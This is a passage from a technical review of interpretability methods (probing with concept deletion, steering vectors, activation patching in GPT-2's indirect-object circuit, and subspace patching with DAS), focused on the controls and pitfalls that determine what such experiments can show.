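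The bracket results were harder to judge. Pythia lost 0.92, but it also lost 0.42 when 256 random directions, a third of the total, were deleted. For the small networks, Jiang dealt with this by comparing them all after 32 deletions, when random deletion had done little harm to most of them. By then the transformer had lost 0.83, compared with 0.04 when the deleted directions were random. The LSTM and GRU lost 0.28 and 0.14 from random deletion, so the evidence that they needed the bracket count is weaker.

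The one exception was a single run of the small Mamba network on parity, in which 23 deletions lowered a new probe's score to 0.514 but the network lost no accuracy. The network evidently did not need linearly readable parity at that layer. Jiang is wary of drawing strong conclusions from this run because results varied widely between runs.

### The most readable layer may not be the most important

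Researchers often probe every layer and then intervene at the layer where the probe scores highest. Jiang's layer-by-layer results on the bracket task show why this can go wrong. Layer numbers start at 0, and the losses come from deleting a single direction.

| Model | Layer where the probe did best | Relative loss there | Layer where deletion did most damage | Relative loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
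| Pythia-160M | 11 | 19% | 7 | 30% |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 4% | 9 | 21% |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46% |

Testing only Mamba's last layer, where the probe was 99% accurate, would have shown almost no effect. Four layers earlier, the same test removed nearly half of the model's above-chance accuracy. Jiang writes that the layer with the highest probe accuracy differed from the layer with the largest effect in every pretrained model. This is true for brackets, but on parity both were layer 11 in Pythia-160M, though the accuracy loss there was only 3.6% and varied a good deal between runs.

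The table shows where each model is most sensitive to losing the probe's direction, which may not be where it uses the bracket count most, because deleting a single direction leaves other copies of the count behind. Fully erasing the count at every layer would come closer to showing where the model uses it most, but Jiang's limit of 256 directions was often too low to complete the erasure even at one layer.

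The "best" layer can also be arbitrary. In the small Mamba network, probes reached 100% on brackets at more than one layer, so the layer that counted as best varied with the training run. Deletion reduced performance by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the next. Jiang solves this by taking the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the top score.

### Deleting too much

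The random control can expose a weakness in iterative nullspace projection. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated part of the BERT experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). Deleting detailed parts of speech reduced word accuracy to 14.6%, but deleting the same number of random directions reduced it to 4.9%. Random deletion also reduced accuracy more than deleting grammatical relations did. Only the result for broad parts of speech passed the control.

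Much of the trouble comes from using the probe to choose what to delete. *LEACE* (2023) proves that a linear probe can gain nothing from the activations exactly when every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average activation. If those averages are all equal, the probe's average score is the same for every class, and no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activation.

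For a property with two values, deleting the direction between the two averages is therefore enough. In Jiang's example, the averages are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns every activation into (0, 0), which removes both copies of *y*. Deleting the direction of a probe's weights can fail because it need not match the direction between the averages.

Parity has only two values, yet the iterative method deleted between 66 and 100 directions on average from Jiang's small networks. Some of those directions may have carried other information that the networks needed. The random control rules out general damage from a deletion of that size, but it cannot rule out the loss of other information related to parity.

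*LEACE* proposes a method of the same name that equalises the averages with the smallest possible change to the activations. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used it to delete detailed parts of speech, word accuracy fell to 71%, compared with 94% for random deletion. When they deleted grammatical relations, accuracy fell to 87%, compared with 9% for the iterative method. So BERT uses grammatical relations, but far less than the 9% figure suggests. Supplying the correct labels again brought accuracy back to about 97%.

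The choice of method can also change where a property seems to matter. In the BERT experiments in *LEACE*, the iterative method did the most damage at layer 6 and the smaller deletion did the most at layer 11. In Meta's LLaMA-7B, removing part-of-speech information before every layer raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Random deletion left it at 0.69, while a less precise method raised it to 3.24. These results support the claim that the model uses parts of speech, but the estimate of how much it uses them depends partly on the method.

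Deletion may not be the best intervention. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) studied how BERT chooses a verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". They intervened on whether the subject was singular or plural, then used separately trained probes to check that this had changed and that the number of the other noun ("keys") had not. Every method involved a tradeoff between changing the first and preserving the second, and none was reliable at all layers. Switching the subject from singular to plural was much more reliable than deleting the information about its number.

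### Deleting too little

All these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, but the model's later layers are non-linear and might use information in another form. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) removed information about gender so that one type of non-linear classifier could no longer recover it, but other types still could. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem of non-linear erasure as largely open. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every non-linear classifier without severely damaging the activations, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could hold the property in something like encrypted form.

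A model can also recover information that a researcher has deleted. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with no input words masked, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. A model that loses no accuracy after such a deletion may therefore have worked out the property again from other information.

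### What steering can show

Steering can show that a direction controls the model's behaviour without showing that the model normally uses that direction. The added vector may push activations to values that no ordinary prompt produces, or affect the output through a path that the model does not normally use.

Any large enough push will disturb a model, so a steering experiment needs to compare its effect with that of random directions of the same length (matched-norm directions). *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used this control and two stricter ones to test contrastive activation addition, which computes a direction from the difference in activations between examples with and without a behaviour. One stricter control computed the direction from shuffled labels, and the other used directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts just as much as the real ones. The real directions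 shifted the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero. The effect therefore depended on the particular directions, but this does not show that the model itself uses them to produce the behaviour.

Steering a model along a random direction can also change its behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two of the strengths tested. The direction taken from the probe still outperformed it by 18 to 34 points, so the finding held. If the probe direction's effect had been weaker, comparing it only with an unsteered model would have been misleading. A single random direction is also a weak control, since another might have had a different effect.

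*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how badly a steering result can mislead without this control. The first experiment steered Llama-3.1-8B along a harm direction, and 23% of the model's replies flipped between complying and refusing, which looked like evidence that the direction controlled the decision. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the test at layer 12 on 100 items, with 20 random directions for comparison. Each added vector was either half as long as the residual stream vector or the same length.

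This time the harm direction flipped no replies at either size. Among replies that had been close to the dividing line, a random direction at the 95th percentile flipped 61% at the smaller size and 83% at the larger.

The reason is that the experiment measured an effect by counting flipped replies. A reply flips when its margin, the model's lean towards one answer or the other, changes sign. Most margins started close to zero, and the random directions disrupted them enough that many changed sign. The harm direction shifted every margin towards the safe side. The average margin was already on that side, at −1.8, and moved a further 2.1 or 2.6 points, which strengthened the lean without reversing it.

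The harm direction had a consistent effect that the flip count did not capture. But the count was also high for directions that only added noise, so the original 23% flip rate is no longer good evidence that the harm direction controls the model's decisions. Reblitz-Richardson did not repeat the test on Qwen2.5-14B, where the first experiment had flipped 33% of replies.

Steering can also fail on a property that the model does use. The usual method adds the same vector to every prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that this works less well when the activation differences between contrasting examples point in different directions. The vector is the average of these differences, so it then represents each of them poorly, and a model may rely on the property in every answer yet barely respond to the vector.

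## What does an activation patching effect show?

Unlike steering, activation patching inserts an activation that the model computed on a real prompt, so a researcher can pick two prompts that differ in one respect and trace that difference through the network. The result is one number per site, but that number can also change with the choice of prompts, the direction of the swap, how the output is measured and the state of the rest of the model.

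### Three runs on one sentence

Much of what researchers know about patching comes from one small task in an old model, GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

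A basic patching experiment on this sentence takes three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and saves its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary", so that the answer should now be "John", and runs the model again.
3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted sentence once more, but the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with its value from the clean run. The later layers compute as usual.

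The researcher measures the same quantity in all three runs, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Suppose (these numbers are invented) it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The usual score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall outside this range, because a patch may overshoot the clean result or push the output the wrong way (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted results are close together. If the clean logit difference were 3 and the corrupted one 2.9, a patch that raised the difference by only 0.1 would score 1.

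If information passes through four sites in turn, each might score 0.75, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a site performs three quarters of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that a component's saved activation already reflects the clean output of everything before it, so restoring a late component also restores the earlier work that reached it. In the extreme case, restoring the whole residual stream at the last token after the last layer gives a score of 1 on any task, because the model computes the next word from that vector alone.

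Wang and colleagues mostly used a narrower method, path patching, in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components. This separates a head that affects the answer directly from one that works through another head. Starting from the logits and tracing backwards, they arrived at a circuit of 26 heads with three main steps:

- **Duplicate-token heads** detect that "John" has already appeared.
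- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject) use this signal to steer the next group's attention away from "John".
- **Name-mover heads** attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.

Previous-token heads and induction heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Two negative name movers do the opposite of the name movers and lower the logit of the name they attend to.

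### Restoring clean activations and inserting corrupted ones

The experiment above is denoising, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary for the behaviour. The two methods can identify different components, even though they look symmetric.

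Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the reason with a component C that receives input from A and B. If C acts as an AND gate, it produces the right answer only when both inputs are correct, whereas an OR gate needs only one correct input.

| Connection | Restore A in the corrupted run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The right answer disappears |
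| OR | The right answer returns | No effect, because B is still correct |

The same holds for B. Patching one component at a time therefore misses both inputs to an AND gate when denoising, and both inputs to an OR gate when noising. Both methods find C in either case.

Both patterns occur in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched every head in both directions on 1,000 pairs of prompts, using three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Restoring name mover 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from 0) raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting the same head in the clean run lowered it by only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. This is roughly what an OR gate would produce, since the rest of the circuit can still supply the name when this head is corrupted.

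The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads behaved more like inputs to an AND gate. Restoring any one of them did almost nothing, because the rest of the model was still processing a sentence without a repeated name. Corrupting them in the clean run did enough damage that all nine ranked among the top 26 heads. A researcher using only denoising would have missed nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. Using only noising would have led them to badly underrate the strongest name mover.

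How closely the two rankings agree depends on the prompts. When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the rank correlation was 0.919 (1 means identical rankings). With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. Rankings can agree closely and still be incomplete. With swapped names, all four induction heads dropped out of the top 26 under noising, including one that had ranked second with unrelated names.

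### The choice of corruption and metric

The induction heads dropped out of the results because patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. A sentence with its names swapped still contains a repeated name, so the swap cannot reveal components that respond to repetition itself. Heimersheim and Nanda advise making small changes to the prompt to find what a component tracks, and larger ones to check that a proposed circuit is complete.

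*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt to test how much such choices matter. Token replacement swaps the key word for a similar one, which leaves an ordinary sentence. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the key word's starting vector, which removes the information without needing a substitute word.

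Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupting the landmark with either noise or token replacement and then restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. With noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16, but with token replacement the peak was barely visible. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. The difference matters because Meng and colleagues had used noise in an influential 2022 study that located factual recall in these middle layers.

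The two methods also identified different heads on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda found signs that the noise had disrupted the circuit as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, their attention averaged 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the other name. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49).

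On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. They call their evidence tentative and do not claim that results obtained with noise are false, but they still recommend token replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists. The reason seems sound: if the corrupted run is itself abnormal, a patch that fails to restore the answer is hard to interpret.

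Activation patching can miss a component because of the metric used. With token replacement, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03. A probability cannot fall below zero, so restoring a head that works against the correct name could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of about 0.027. Restoring negative name mover 11.10 lowered the probability by 0.022, so the head went undetected. The logit difference has no lower limit, and with that metric they detected both negative heads.

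The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally. Such a head helps the model produce a name but not choose between the two, so it doesn't belong in an account of that choice. If a researcher cares about more than two possible answers, a measure that compares full output distributions, such as KL divergence, can be a reasonable alternative.

The choice of which word to corrupt can matter just as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and measured the logit difference, they found only one of the three name movers with either method. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they found all three with almost every combination of method and metric. A list of important heads therefore needs to include the prompts and metric used to identify them.

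### Backup heads and self-repair

After identifying the three name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated them all at once by replacing their outputs with averages from other sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had appeared to write the answer, because other heads were now raising the logit of the correct name. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". Judged by this ablation alone, the name movers would have seemed almost irrelevant.

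This effect, called self-repair, is not peculiar to one task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating one attention layer can make another compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, then measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They began with a head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to the correct word's logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and nothing else changes, ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, changes elsewhere have made up the rest:

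self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, so the model predicted the word better without the head.

Some self-repair is a side effect of normalization rather than a safety mechanism. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, so the remaining contributions are larger after the division than they were before the removal. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

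Later components may also have been cancelling part of the head's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both changes, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The two negative name movers work like this, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to them 39% of the self-repair that follows ablation of the name movers.

True backup, in which another head takes over the ablated head's function, is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without it. Some of the original backup heads may not be backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the ablation, replacing the name movers' activations with activations from corrupted prompts instead of averages. Three of the four backup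 heads that most resembled name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated. Head 10.2, another of the eight backup heads, did behave as a backup, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31 after the ablation.

A small ablation effect therefore shows only that the model can perform the task without a component, not that it normally does. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a large direct effect and perfect self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. Ablating that head alone cannot distinguish these cases. Measuring its direct effect and ablating it together with its likely backups would give a better answer.

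Self-repair is a less serious problem for a researcher who only wants to find the main components. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues found that compensation made up for about 70% of the loss, and the remaining 30% of a large effect is usually still visible. Moderately important components are more likely to be missed, because whether they are found can depend on the amount of self-repair.

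Backup heads also complicate the test of a whole circuit. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their circuit with its average activation, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a good score on this test doesn't establish that a circuit is complete. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. Most removals affected the two similarly, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal left their logit differences 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the full model contains something that the circuit lacks.

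### Why separate effects may not add up

A description of a circuit usually combines effects that researchers measured one site at a time. This works only if the effects stay roughly the same when other parts of the circuit change, which they don't always do. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped while the circuit was intact, since ablating them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, the same heads pushed the output toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raised the logit difference by 1.08.

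Zhang and Nanda found a similar mismatch on factual prompts. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers together, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether patching one site at a time could detect such interactions. Suppose site A feeds site B, and each site's output is summarised by one number. Let *u* be the change in A's output from its clean value and *v* the change in B's. When a researcher patches A, B recomputes its output from the new input. In the simplest case, *v* is a constant multiple of *u*, written *v* = *mu*. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value because it comes earlier, so *u* = 0.

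All the data therefore lie on two lines, v = mu and u = 0. The expression u(v − mu) is zero on both, so adding any multiple of it to a theory of how the two sites affect the answer does not change any single-site prediction.

In an invented example with m = 1, the change in the logit difference is u + v under one theory and u + v + u(v − u) under a rival theory.

| Run | u | v | First theory | Rival theory |
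|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The theories predict the same results for the clean run and for both single-site patches, so repeating those experiments cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ only when the researcher controls both outputs at once.

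### How much single-site patching can miss

Kadu and colleagues calculated how many such rival theories there are. They considered every cubic formula, meaning any sum of powers and products of the site values up to the third degree. With two sites, a cubic has ten terms, each with its own coefficient:

1, u, v, u², uv, v², u³, u²v, uv², v³

Patching A alone makes *v* depend on *u*, so the ten terms reduce to a cubic in *u*, which has four coefficients. Patching B alone gives a cubic in *v*, with four more. Both cubics include the clean run, so one of the eight numbers is a duplicate and the patches determine only 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 of the 10 dimensions. They leave the other 3 undetermined, which correspond to u(v − mu) and its products with *u* and *v*.

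The same count works for *k* sites, again assuming straight-line connections:

- coefficients in the cubic: (k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3) / 6
- coefficients that single-site patching can fix: 1 + 3k

With five sites, the cubic has 56 coefficients. The data determine 16, which leaves 40 dimensions (71.4%) undetermined. Testing every combination of four values per site would determine all 56 coefficients, but it would take 1,024 runs.

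These percentages measure the range of theories that the data cannot separate, not the probability that a published circuit is wrong, since most of those theories may be false. They also depend on the straight-line assumption. Kadu and colleagues proved that exact blindness begins only with fifth-degree terms for a simplified normalisation step. It never occurs for a simplified version of softmax, the function that sets attention weights.

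In real models, B's recomputed values scatter around a line, so single-site patching may provide some evidence about the interaction. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of the experiment on GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with a pair of attention layers and many replacement values. Single-site patching always gave some evidence about every cubic theory, but that evidence was often weak. In 171 of the runs, the mean square of the hidden term u(v − mu), adjusted to fit the data, was more than ten times larger when the researchers patched both sites together than when they patched one. In 180 runs, this increase was greater than for 95% of randomly chosen terms.

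The 185 runs shared prompts and tasks, so they are not independent confirmations, and Kadu and colleagues designed the analysis after inspecting the data. The result concerns how easily each kind of patching would reveal an interaction. A direct measurement is needed to determine whether the models contain one.

### The four-run contrast

To measure an interaction directly, the researcher checks whether B's effect changes when A changes. Write *a* and *b* for the clean outputs of the two sites, *a'* and *b'* for their replacements, and *y* for the logit difference. The contrast uses four runs:

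[y(a', b') − y(a', b)] − [y(a, b') − y(a, b)]

The second bracket is B's ordinary patching effect, measured while A is clean. The first bracket is the effect of the same replacement after A has changed. If the contrast is zero, that change in A leaves B's effect the same. In the invented example, the first theory gives (3 − 1) − (2 − 0) = 0, while the rival gives (4 − 0) − (2 − 0) = 2, because B's effect has doubled.

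Single-site patching normally leaves out the two runs with *a'*. In y(a', b), the researcher has to hold B at its clean output, because letting B recompute would mix B's response to A into the measurement.

Kadu and colleagues ran all four combinations on the indirect-object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They had 31 usable cases, each a pair of heads tested on one of three prompts. In the median case, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size. Each case's figure is a root-mean-square average over 256 pairs of replacement outputs, and the largest single change within a case was typically 17.4%.

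The extra runs were worth making because the single-site data could not replace them. A cubic formula fitted to those data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for guessing zero.

A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts across eight sentence templates also found small interactions. The median interaction was below 0.10 logits in every template, and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. The 1% limit is less strict than it looks, because in the earlier data this range was about 6.5 times the typical effect.

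The replication also tested early heads with no known role in the task, to see whether the published pairs interact more than they do. Most contrasts for the early heads were too close to rounding error to allow a comparison. The preregistered plan required every criterion to be met, so Kadu and colleagues describe the result as exploratory. Both size criteria were met in all eight templates, so the evidence that the interaction is small on the tested sentences is still fairly good.

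The two heads may still interact even if the contrast here is small. The experiment fixes the name mover's output, so it cannot show whether an S-inhibition head changes what the name mover writes, which is how Wang and colleagues think the circuit works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute and found much larger interactions elsewhere in the circuit. When they ablated S-inhibition head 8.6, the damage done by negative name mover 10.7 fell from 1.25 logits to 0.62.

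## When does patching mislead?

A researcher can patch correctly and still draw a false conclusion. This can happen when the patch replaces only part of an activation, when it creates an activation that no prompt would produce, or when the researcher estimates the patch's effect instead of running the patch.

### Patching along a single direction

A head or an MLP layer usually carries several pieces of information at once, so swapping its whole output is a blunt test. If the model stores one feature along one direction, a researcher can patch that direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a direction *v* of length 1, the formula is

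patched = target + (v · source − v · target) v

Here *target* is the activation in the run that receives the patch, and *source* is the activation from the other prompt. Researchers often find *v* with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answers in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that a direction can pass this test for the wrong reason. This can happen even in an activation of two numbers, (x, 0). Here x is 1 or −1 and tracks the feature, but no later layer uses it. The second number would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every prompt. The model must therefore be using some other component to do the task.

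Now take (−1, 0) as the target, (1, 0) as the source and (1, 1)/√2 as the direction. The source extends 1/√2 along this direction and the target −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, although it was 0 in both prompts, and the output changes. The prompts differed only in the first number, but patching along the diagonal direction turned that difference into a change in the second. Patching the whole activation would give (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. An effect is therefore suspect if it appears when a researcher patches one direction but vanishes when they patch the whole activation.

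### Evidence from names and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, the name movers use information from the S-inhibition heads about whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues patched activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch would make the model choose the wrong name.

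They ran DAS at two sites, both at the last token. One was the residual stream after layer 8, which the signal has to pass through. The other was the set of hidden activations inside the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the circuit. They then split each direction into two parts. One part is silent, meaning that the next set of weights cancels it out completely, and the other part can affect what follows. (For the residual stream, they used the weights with which the name movers read it as a stand-in for everything that follows.)

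| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: DAS direction without its silent part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its silent part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

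Removing 100% of the logit difference would give the two names equal logits on average. The MLP results match the two-number example. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues also found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so DAS can evidently find a working direction in a layer that has learned nothing about the task.

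The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect when its silent part was removed, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

Makelov and colleagues got more striking results on factual recall. They took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and fitted a separate direction to each pair in a single MLP layer. Patching along this direction could switch the model's answer, for example from Paris to Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the silent part of the direction, and patching the whole MLP layer did almost nothing. They also proved that every patch of this kind has an equivalent edit to the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers had managed to change the facts a model recalls by editing layers that did not seem to store them.

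Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common, but they argue for this only informally. Many MLP layers lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Such a layer receives the signal, and its output weights can write to the same direction, even if it normally contributes nothing to the task.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept the basic measurements but interpret them differently. In their replication, patching in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, and patching in the MLP flipped 4%. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both papers.

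They regard flipping 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. DAS directions in their own work often flip around 85%, so they argue that nobody should take the MLP direction for a discovery. In their view, the 46.7% drop in logit difference looks more impressive only because a logit difference can halve without changing any answers. This is a fair objection for the indirect-object task, but it doesn't explain the factual recall results, where the patches did change answers.

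Wu and colleagues object that, in the experiment with facts, each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. It is unsurprising that some direction can swap two answers under those conditions, and that direction would probably fail on any other fact. Makelov and colleagues agree that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But testing on new examples doesn't fully solve the problem, because the 46.7% on the indirect-object task came from prompts that DAS had not seen in training.

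The reply also argues that removing the silent part is a bad test, because it can reject a good direction. Suppose a network has three hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1). Its output is x and comes entirely from the third number, so the right direction is (0, 0, 1). Without its silent part, this direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from x = 5 into x = 1, the full direction raised the output from 1 to 5, while the shortened one raised it only to 1.8, a fifth of the increase.

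This counterexample depends on leaving the shortened vector at a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula requires a length of 1. After rescaling, the patched activation is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the mismatch worse, but in their example it removes the mismatch. Their more general point still holds. A model can represent part of a feature in directions that the next weights ignore, so a good direction can have a large silent part.

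The remaining dispute is partly about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues see these directions as facts about how the network is built. The patch supports the claim that a direction can control the answer, but it is not enough to show that the model normally uses that direction. To show that, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching where all the information must pass, such as the residual stream, and then checking which components write to the direction and which read it. The two groups also disagree about how often DAS finds misleading directions in practice, which neither paper measured.

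### Activations that no prompt produces

In the two-number example, the patch produced (0, 1), an activation the model would never compute by itself. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how common such activations are. Simple geometry suggests they are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class of prompts fill a disc of radius r, centred on zero. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r), both normal activations for that class, gives (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther than the edge of the disc. Among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes avoids the problem.

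Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, patching with DAS, and passing activations through a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features). All three moved the activations away from their natural distribution by more than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

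They stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The unusual part of an activation is harmless to a claim about the model's output if later layers ignore it. It is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In a small network that they built by hand, adding the average difference in activation between classes A and B made the network classify two B examples as A. One change came from a unit that A examples normally use, but the other came entirely from a unit that was inactive on every natural example. An experimenter who looked only at the output would have counted both as successes.

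An unusual activation can also seem harmless on the prompts tested but change the answer in another context. Grant and colleagues proposed training DAS to stay close to natural activations. In an artificial task, this reduced the distance to the natural distribution from 0.032 to 0.007 with no loss of accuracy. But they had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Testing for hidden pathways

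To compare possible tests, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) created such cases by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers did not change, but an intervention could activate them. Switching the pathways off again showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" after openings like "The king from Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

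A patched activation that lies close to natural ones is weak evidence that the patch worked through the normal mechanism. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures were worse than guessing at separating successes that relied on a planted pathway from genuine ones, with an AUROC of only 0.21 to 0.46. The planted-pathway successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that small changes could alter the answer through the planted pathways, while a genuine success often needed a larger change.

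Their own test looks at what happens after the patched site:

1. Run ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, and record the range of every later MLP neuron.
2. Repeat the intervention while keeping each of these neurons within its range.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears.

If the answer depended on neurons doing something they never normally do, most of the preference should disappear. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version, which first moves the later activations towards similar natural ones, raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but it still scored 0.48 on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.

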